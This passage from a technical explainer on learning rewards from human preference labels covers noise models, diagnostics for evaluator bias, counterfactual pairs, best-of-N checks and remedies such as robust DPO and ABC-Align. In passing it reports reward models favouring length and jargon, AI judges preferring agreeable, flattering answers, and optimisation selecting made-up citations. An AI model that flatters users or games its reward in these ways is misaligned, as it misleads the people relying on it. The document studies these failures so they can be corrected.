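For a careless evaluator, β would be lower than 1 but the same in all three sets.

Ghosal and colleagues found that the fitted β varies more for optimistic people than for myopic ones. A second diagnostic is the KL divergence between a person's behavior and that of a Boltzmann-rational person, computed for many candidate rewards. Some of these rewards gave a close match for myopic people, but none made the noise model fit very optimistic or pessimistic people.

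Both diagnostics can look fine even when the true reward can't be recovered. Ghosal and colleagues found this for people with a discount factor of 0.1, who care almost entirely about the next step. The variance of β and the KL divergence were both close to zero, but the fitted noise model still did worse than the correct model of the bias.

For example, suppose such a person chooses between two goals that are three steps away and differ in reward by 4. The difference counts for only 4 × 0.1³, or 0.004, so with β = 1 the person picks the better goal 50.1 percent of the time. A β close to zero fits this behavior almost perfectly, and it would fit just as well if the rewards were reversed. A developer therefore also has to check whether the best-fitting reward fits clearly better than the others. In the simulations, all the candidate rewards fit the person's behavior about equally well.

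A low KL divergence also means only that some reward explains the choices. The length-biased labels fit perfectly, but with the wrong reward.

An unexpectedly low β can mean that the reward model lacks a feature that people care about. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) tested this with a robot arm carrying a cup. The robot considered three features: the efficiency of the movement, the cup's distance from the table, and its distance from a laptop. It estimated β for each combination of weights on these features. Doubling the weights and halving β gives the same predictions, so the researchers fixed the overall size of the weights to make values of β comparable.

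Twelve people guided the robot arm by hand. When the researchers asked them to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β for the correct weights. When the researchers asked them to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a distance the robot had no feature for, every combination of weights had a low β.

This sign can be missing when the robot lacks the right feature, or appear when the robot has it. In one setup, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the robot confidently inferred that the person cared about the laptop. In another, people tried to keep the cup close to the table. The best path by the robot's definition goes straight down, but most people lowered the cup gradually. A single demonstration therefore looked noisy even though the robot had the right feature. Combining all 12 demonstrations solved the second problem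 and reduced the first.

Bobu and colleagues then had 12 other people correct the robot by pushing it as it moved. One version of the robot learned less from pushes that its model couldn't explain, and the other gave every push the same weight. When the corrections concerned a feature that the robot's model lacked, the first version had significantly lower regret. When the model included the feature, the two versions did about equally well.

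In a text reward model, a low β appears as small differences between scores. Careless labeling also causes these, but repeated labels can show whether it is the reason. If evaluators repeat 90 percent of their choices but a large model trained on plenty of labels predicts only 60 percent of them, carelessness can't explain the small differences. The problem of correlated features is harder to detect. A reward model that can't check facts may fit a preference for accurate answers using their length or confident tone, and its β would look normal.

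### Changing one feature at a time

A developer can test a trained reward model directly with counterfactual pairs, two versions of an answer that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote each answer to add more of the feature, and then rewrote that version to take the feature out again. The researchers compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would affect both.

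Three people judged each pair. The researchers recruited evaluators online for four of the features but judged vagueness themselves, because the questions required technical knowledge. They tested three AI judges and four reward models trained on the same public dataset, Skywork.

They measured skew, which is how often a model prefers the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration, which is how often its choice conflicts with the majority of the three people. Skew means little without the human figure for comparison. The reward models preferred lists 89.5 percent of the time, but people preferred them at about the same rate. The models preferred the longer version 60.1 percent of the time, compared with 33.7 percent for people. For jargon, the figures were 47.5 and 20.9 percent.

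Overall, the reward models conflicted with the human majority in 39.4 percent of cases. The correlations mentioned earlier come from these pairs, and averaged −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models'. Agreement with the user was an exception, since the reward models favored it slightly less than people did. The AI judges, however, chose the more agreeable version about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people. These judges date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may differ.

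The 39.4 percent figure exaggerates the effect of bias, because the human majorities are themselves noisy. Bharadwaj and colleagues report agreement on a scale where a unanimous vote counts as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Three people choosing at random would score 75 percent, or 71 percent if they declared a tie as often as they chose each answer. The annotators scored 71.9 percent for length and 74.1 percent for agreement with the user, so the majority on any one of these pairs is weak evidence of what people prefer. Annotators agreed more on lists (80.7 percent) and vagueness (85.7 percent). The difference in skew is a better measure of bias because it averages over all 100 pairs.

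The study also suggests that a reward model can have a bias that its evaluators lack. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the training data, an answer with jargon beat one without it 54.4 percent of the time. Yet when only the jargon changed, people usually chose the answer without it. In the training data, jargon probably came with other qualities, such as expertise, and the reward models learned to favor the jargon itself. This explanation isn't certain, because the two groups of evaluators were different. Still, a developer who finds a bias in the reward model has to check the labels before blaming the evaluators.

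Bharadwaj and colleagues then used counterfactual pairs to correct the reward models. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. The preferred answer stayed the same, which trained the models not to favor answers for having the feature. They trained on 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals for the second column.

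| Feature | Change in skew | Change in conflicts with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |
| Agreement with the user | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and scores on RewardBench barely changed. But miscalibration clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. The reward models had not favored lists or agreement more than people did, so training against these features probably overcorrected the models. A developer should measure how much both the model and people favor a feature before correcting for it.

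Counterfactual pairs test only the features that someone thought to change. *RewardExplainer* (2026) used feedback on such pairs to search for less obvious biases and found six. Training on rewritten rejected answers then improved three reward models on two tests of bias and largely preserved their general performance. *BiasReducer* (2026) edits reward models without retraining them, and the most effective corrections varied between models and datasets. A developer therefore can't assume that a new reward model has the same biases as the last one.

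### Comparing reward with expert scores as N grows

Before training a policy, a developer can use best-of-N to find out what optimization will do. The policy writes N answers to each prompt, the reward model picks one, and experts who don't know N score it. The developer repeats this with larger values of N and plots the reward and the expert score together.

If scoring errors are independent of quality and light-tailed, the reward and the expert score both keep rising. If the reward model rewards a feature that is harmful in large amounts, the expert score eventually falls while the reward keeps rising.

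A gap between the curves can appear even when evaluators are unbiased. Gao and colleagues found one with error-free labels, and heavy-tailed random errors can also cause one. To find the cause, a developer can compare the answers chosen at small and large N. If the chosen answers become much longer or more flattering as N grows, the developer can use counterfactual pairs to test whether that feature itself raises the reward model's score.

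The test can also miss failures that appear only under stronger optimization. In the example with made-up citations, best-of-10 looked safe, but best-of-1,000 almost always chose a made-up citation. Reinforcement learning can move the policy even further than best-of-1,000, which moves it by a KL divergence of at most 5.9. The experts need enough time and information to judge the answers properly. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, evaluators working under a time limit approved more outputs after training even though correctness had barely improved.

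### The tests in order

| Stage | Test | If errors are random | If errors are biased | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling | Repeat pairs with answers swapped | Swapping causes no extra changes | Swapping causes extra changes | Any bias toward the content of answers |
| Labeling | Agreement between evaluators | Agreement falls | Agreement can rise | Any shared bias |
| Labeling | Relabeling by experts | Disagreements favor no feature beyond chance | Disagreements favor one feature | Biases that experts share |
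| After a first fit | Prediction errors against features | No correlation | Correlation with a feature such as length | Biases that the model has learned |
| After a first fit | Learning curves | Accuracy approaches the ceiling set by repeats | Accuracy flattens early, or a gap to expert labels remains | Learned biases, if there are no expert labels |
| After a first fit | Fitted β for several known rewards | Similar values | Different values | Behavior that hardly depends on the reward |
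| After a first fit | KL divergence to the best-fitting reward | Close to zero | High for every reward | Biases that a wrong reward can explain |
| After a first fit | Unexpectedly low β | Repeated labels are inconsistent too | Repeated labels are consistent | Missing features that correlate with known ones |
| Finished reward model | Counterfactual pairs | Model and people favor the feature equally often | Model favors it more or less often than people | Features that nobody tests |
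| Before policy training | Best-of-N with expert scores | Reward and expert score rise together | Expert score levels off or falls | Failures that need stronger optimization |

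## What works better when the noise model fails, and at what cost?

A developer who finds a systematic bias can refine the noise model, correct the biased labels with trusted ones, or try to learn how evaluators choose. Each remedy relies on information that the preference labels alone don't contain.

| Remedy | What the developer must know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Robust loss | The share of labels that random errors reversed | Leaves systematic errors in place |
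| Separate β for each evaluator | Who labeled each pair | Can favor a bias that most evaluators share |
| Lower β for suspect labels | Which choices reflect a bias | Depends on a judge that may share the bias |
| Trusted labels beside biased ones | The right label for a sample of pairs | Misses any bias in the trusted labels |
| Learning the bias from behavior | Some true rewards, or that people choose almost optimally | Needs an accurate model of how people plan |

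### A loss for random flips

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that the developer knows the flip rate q, the share of labels that random errors have reversed. If ℓ is the ordinary penalty for a label, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), their robust penalty is

[(1 − q) × ℓ(label) − q × ℓ(reversed label)] / (1 − 2q)

The subtraction cancels the average effect of the flips. If A wins a share s of the labels, training with the robust penalty has the same effect as ordinary training on labels where A's share is (s − q)/(1 − 2q). For the careless evaluator, s is 63.9 percent and q is 20 percent, so the corrected share is 73.1 percent, the same as an unbiased evaluator would produce.

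The table shows the penalty for the pair in which A is better by one unit. It also includes label smoothing, a common alternative that adds a little of the reversed label's penalty instead of subtracting it.

| Penalty, with q = 20% | Careless evaluator | Evaluator who favors length, A is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.57 | −0.60 |
| Label smoothing | 0.34 | −0.35 |
| Robust | 1.00 | −1.06 |

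The robust penalty fully corrects for carelessness but makes the length bias worse. It multiplies the gap between A's share and 50 percent by 1/(1 − 2q), whichever answer is ahead, so it can't change the winner. A developer could easily apply it to length bias by mistake, because across the two kinds of pairs in the earlier example, the evaluator who favors length picks the better answer 64.3 percent of the time, the same accuracy that random flips at a rate of 19 percent would produce.

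The method works well when label flips are random. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue movie reviews in a positive tone, used a sentiment classifier as the true reward, and flipped 40 percent of the labels. The table shows the average true reward.

| Training | Ordinary | Label smoothing | Robust | Ordinary, no flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

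The robust penalty doesn't restore the information that flips destroy, so training needs more labels, roughly 1/(1 − 2q)² times as many as without flips, according to Chowdhury and colleagues. They suggest choosing q by testing several values on held-back labels, but this test can't reveal a bias that those labels share with the training labels.

### A separate β for each evaluator

Another refinement gives each evaluator a separate β, so that careful people count for more than careless ones. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites several methods that vary β with expertise or reliability. Using separate βs helps if evaluators differ only in how noisy they are, but it can backfire if most of them share a bias.

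Suppose three evaluators label pairs in which one answer is better and one is longer, and quality and length are unrelated. Two evaluators pick the longer answer 90 percent of the time, and the third picks the better answer 90 percent of the time. With a single β for all three, the reward model learns a bonus of 1.37 for the longer answer and 0.83 for the better one. With a separate β for each evaluator, the best fit gives the first two a β of 2.2 and the third a β of 0. The reward then depends only on length, because the model treats the third evaluator's choices as pure noise.

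### Lowering β for choices that look biased

The method of Horter and colleagues varies β from label to label. An AI judge reads the question, both answers and the evaluator's choice, then estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The label's β is

β = σ(k(t − D))

Here t is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. In the larger of the two experiments, t was 0.4 and k was 30, which gives a label with D = 0.3 a β of 0.95 and a label with D = 0.5 a β of 0.05. A label with a β near 0 has almost no effect on training.

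One example is a famous question about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Most people say that Linda is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because the first group is part of the second. If three evaluators make this mistake and a fourth answers correctly, the result depends on the judge.

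| Judge | β for the correct label | β for each wrong label | Fitted lead of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | −1.1 |
| Recognizes the bias | 0.95 | 0.05 | +2.6 |
| Can't tell | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2.2 |
| Shares the bias | 0.05 | 0.95 | −4.9 |

A judge that recognizes the bias lets one correct label outweigh three wrong ones, which no fixed β can do. A judge that can't tell which choice is biased changes only the scale. But if the judge shares the bias, the method gives the correct label almost no weight, and the reward model becomes more confident in the wrong answer.

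Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of multiple-choice questions designed to trigger cognitive biases. For each question, they kept one correct option and one biased option, and simulated evaluators who chose the biased one three times out of four. They then trained a reward model and a policy. On the larger set, which covers 29 biases, the policy chose the correct option 42.4 percent of the time before training. Training with β = 1 lowered this to 1.8 percent, and other fixed values did about as badly. Training with the variable β raised it to 67.6 percent, and the resulting policy did about as well as the starting model on a general test of truthfulness.

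The gain depended almost entirely on how accurately the judge detected each bias. For the 21 biases it detected with more than 85 percent accuracy, the variable β improved results by over 80 percentage points over the fixed one. For the four it detected with less than 55 percent accuracy, the improvement was at most 1 point. Horter and colleagues note that even these nearly random judges did no harm, but accuracy with the fixed β was about 2 percent, so it had almost no room to fall.

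They also tested the method's tolerance for errors by adding random noise to the judge's scores. Even when the noise reduced the judge's accuracy from 83 to 57 percent, the changes to β still favored correct labels on balance. Like the noise model, this test doesn't cover a judge whose errors all go in the same direction. For such errors, Horter and colleagues used 20 questions with known answers for each bias to find where the judge's scores were systematically backward, and reversed them there. This is a sensible correction for a shared bias, but it requires trusted labels.

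The questions also made the judge's task unusually clear, because when one option is correct and the other is biased, identifying the biased choice amounts to answering the question. The comparisons with fixed and random values of β therefore don't show whether adjusting β works better than training on the judge's own answers. Judging open-ended text is harder. The AI judges Bharadwaj and colleagues tested usually preferred the more agreeable answer, so they might not flag a choice that an evaluator made because of flattery.

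### Correcting many biased labels with a few trusted ones

ABC-Align, the method of Frankel and colleagues, doesn't require anyone to name the bias. The developer has a small set of n pairs with trusted labels and a much larger set with labels only from an AI model. The AI model also labels the small set, so its labels can be compared with the trusted ones. At each training step, ABC-Align combines the gradients (directions of adjustment) from three groups of labels:

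a × (trusted labels, small set) + b × (AI labels, large set) + (1 − a − b) × (AI labels, small set)

The weights on the AI labels add up to 1 − a, so the combination keeps that share of the AI model's bias. Setting a = 1 removes the bias completely, and b then affects only the random error. Earlier methods of this kind fixed a at 1. Frankel and colleagues allow some bias in exchange for less random error. With unlimited AI labels, the best weight is

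a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where B is the size of the AI model's bias and S is the random variance of one trusted label that the AI labels can't help predict.

In the earlier example of biased labels, the bias was 0.25 and the standard deviation was 5. Suppose the AI labels have that bias, the trusted labels have that standard deviation, and the two are otherwise unrelated, so S is 25. The table gives the expected squared error.

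| Trusted labels | Trusted only | AI only | Best combination | Best a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.500 | 0.063 | 0.056 | 0.11 |
| 400 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.50 |
| 5,000 | 0.0050 | 0.063 | 0.0046 | 0.93 |

The lowest possible error is 25/(400 + n), so the AI labels are worth 400 extra trusted labels however many the developer already has. For a developer with 50 trusted labels, that is equivalent to having nine times as many. For one with 5,000, it is equivalent to having 8 percent more. In this example, a method that fixes a at 1 does no better than using trusted labels alone.

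In practice, the developer doesn't know B or S, so ABC-Align adjusts a and b during training, using the differences between the gradients. This adds little computation when the trusted set is small.

Frankel and colleagues first tested this on simulated preferences with a known reward based on 20 features. The AI model's reward was the true one plus an error in a fixed direction, like the bonus b·f that a reward model learns from evaluators who favor length. They used 50 trusted labels and 5,000 AI labels, and varied the error's strength from 0 to 1. At strengths up to 0.4, ABC-Align did almost as well as training on the AI labels alone and better than the other methods, especially on pairs with similar rewards. As the error grew, ABC-Align gave the trusted labels more weight, and its accuracy declined gradually.

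Most of their tests on real preference data used AI labels with random flips. The most relevant exception used labels from other reward models that disagreed with people mostly on style, such as wordiness and formatting. The trusted labels were 5 percent of the Skywork dataset, or roughly 3,900. The table shows accuracy on held-back human labels.

| Source of AI labels | Agreement with people | Trusted only | All labels pooled | Bias fully removed (a = 1) | ABC-Align |
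|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2-large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained model | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

ABC-Align was best in every row, while simple pooling did worse than ignoring the AI labels in the last two rows. Oddly, though, ABC-Align's best result didn't come from the most accurate source, and it gained 5 points from labels that matched people's choices no more often than chance. Some of the differences may therefore be luck or a side effect of the training procedure.

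The trusted labels also define what counts as bias, so ABC-Align can't correct a bias shared by the AI model and the people who supplied the labels.

### Learning the bias from behavior

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn a person's planner, the process that turns rewards into actions, so that they would not have to specify the bias themselves. They represented the planner with a neural network.

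The researchers simulated people moving through 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarding or penalizing squares. Some gave in to nearby temptations, some planned only a few steps ahead, and others misjudged the risk of slipping. The researchers also simulated versions of each person who made random errors.

One program first learned the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. Another, which had no known rewards, first trained its network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. The table compares both with two programs that assumed a fixed planner. For each program, it shows the share of the highest possible reward obtained by acting on the rewards it inferred, averaged over five biases.

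| Program | Bias only | Bias and random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes Boltzmann-rational behavior | 75% | 84% |
| Learns from known rewards | 87% | 93% |
| Learns from a near-optimal start | 87% | 85% |
| Exact planner, assumes near-optimal behavior | 95% | 56% |

The first three programs used the same kind of neural network, so comparing them is fairest. Learning from known rewards beat the noise model by 12 points when people made no random errors and by 9 when they did. But it did worse than the noise model for overconfident people who also made random errors, scoring 79 percent against 84 percent.

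The last program replaced the network with exact calculations. It did not model the biases, yet it did better than the two learning programs when people made no random errors. When people did make random errors, it failed badly because it assumed their behavior was near-optimal. With optimal people, it obtained 98 percent of the possible reward, compared with 87 to 89 percent for the learning programs. Shah and colleagues attribute this gap to approximate planning and expect better neural planners to narrow it.

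Comparing finished answers takes no planning, so preference labels would avoid much of this loss. The developer would still need known rewards or have to assume that choices are near-optimal.

### Why simplicity can't separate values from biases

Shah and colleagues needed such an assumption because behavior alone fits contradictory explanations. Suppose an evaluator consistently picks longer answers:

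- Long answers are good, and the evaluator picks the best answer.
- Long answers are bad, and the evaluator picks the worst answer.

Both explanations predict every label equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann state that this holds for any reward R and planner p. Their reversed planner, −p, does with R what p would do with −R. Applying −p to −R cancels the two minus signs, so (p, R) and (−p, −R) produce identical behavior in every situation.

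When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. In any reasonable programming language, two minus signs add very little length, so the true explanation and its reverse are about equally simple.

Some useless explanations are also among the simplest, such as the one that the person values nothing and happens to act this way. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the explanation we would accept is more complicated, because it has to specify the strength of every bias in every situation. The result about the reversed pair doesn't depend on this conjecture, and it is worrying on its own because a system that acted on the reversed reward would pursue the opposite of what the person wants.

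Bias is a more serious problem than noise. Suppose a person thinks a box of chocolates is worth $20 and makes random errors when offering a price. That is a simple explanation of the offers, and the average of many offers will be close to $20. Now suppose the person first hears a random number between 0 and 99, and each offer is 80 percent of $20 plus 20 percent of that number, with random errors added. The average offer is $18 when the number is 10 and $34 when it is 90.

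More offers soon rule out purely random error, because the offers rise with the number the person hears. Two explanations remain. Either the chocolates are worth $20 to the person and the number distorts the offer, or the person really values them more after hearing a high number. Both explanations predict the same offers and are about equally simple, so further data can't show which is right. Labels from evaluators who favor length are ambiguous in the same way, because they fit both a bias and a real preference for detail.

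### What a few assumptions can restore

Armstrong and Mindermann expect that a few assumptions about people's values or reasoning could make it possible to infer the rest. In the chocolate example, it is enough to assume that a random number can't change what chocolates are worth. Most people would accept this, but no record of offers could prove it. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions.

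Known rewards can rule out the explanation that a person picks whatever they think is worst. If someone who wants money chooses $10 over $5, they aren't picking the worst option. If they choose the same way when comparing answers, their preference for longer ones can't mean that they think long answers are bad. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that assuming people choose the same way across tasks is a strong assumption, because people may have different biases in different tasks.

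The results of their experiments depended heavily on these assumptions. The program without known rewards obtained an average of 86 percent of the possible reward across all the simulated people when it started from a near-optimal planner, and less than 3 percent when it didn't. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out correcting a bias, but the developer has to supply information from outside the observed behavior. Trusted labels can also provide this information if they are reliable.

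### Weighing the costs

The most predictable cost is extra labels. To correct the judge, Horter and colleagues used 20 known answers for each of 29 biases, or 580 in total. Frankel and colleagues used several thousand trusted labels in their test with biased AI labels. Whether AI labels save money depends on how biased they are. In the example where they replace 400 trusted labels, they save at most $2,000 if experts charge $5 per label. Halving the bias would quadruple the number of trusted labels they replace.

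Using a wrong model of the bias can be worse than spending the effort to collect labels. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student probably underestimated the work. A program that instead assumes the student overvalues immediate rewards might infer that they enjoy writing late at night. A system trying to help could then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

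In the same study, wrongly assuming random errors did less harm than wrongly assuming optimal behavior. A neural planner that assumed optimal behavior obtained only 8.5 percent of the possible reward when people made random errors and had no other bias. One that assumed random errors obtained 74 percent when people made none. A developer who isn't sure which bias is present therefore has good reason to allow for random error in any model of that bias.

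The hardest drawback to measure is the loss of real preferences. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism when an AI judge overrules people's choices. They defend their method by arguing that it intervenes only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. That defense is convincing for the question about Linda, which has a right answer, but weaker for preferences about tone, detail or sympathy.

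Suppose three out of four evaluators prefer a warm answer because they find it more helpful, but the judge wrongly attributes their choices to flattery. The calculation that recovered the correct answer about Linda then puts the colder answer ahead by 2.6. Accuracy on questions with known answers wouldn't reveal this mistake. The developer could ask the evaluators to reconsider the flagged choices with more time and information, although Wu's swapped replies show that people may defend a choice they never made.
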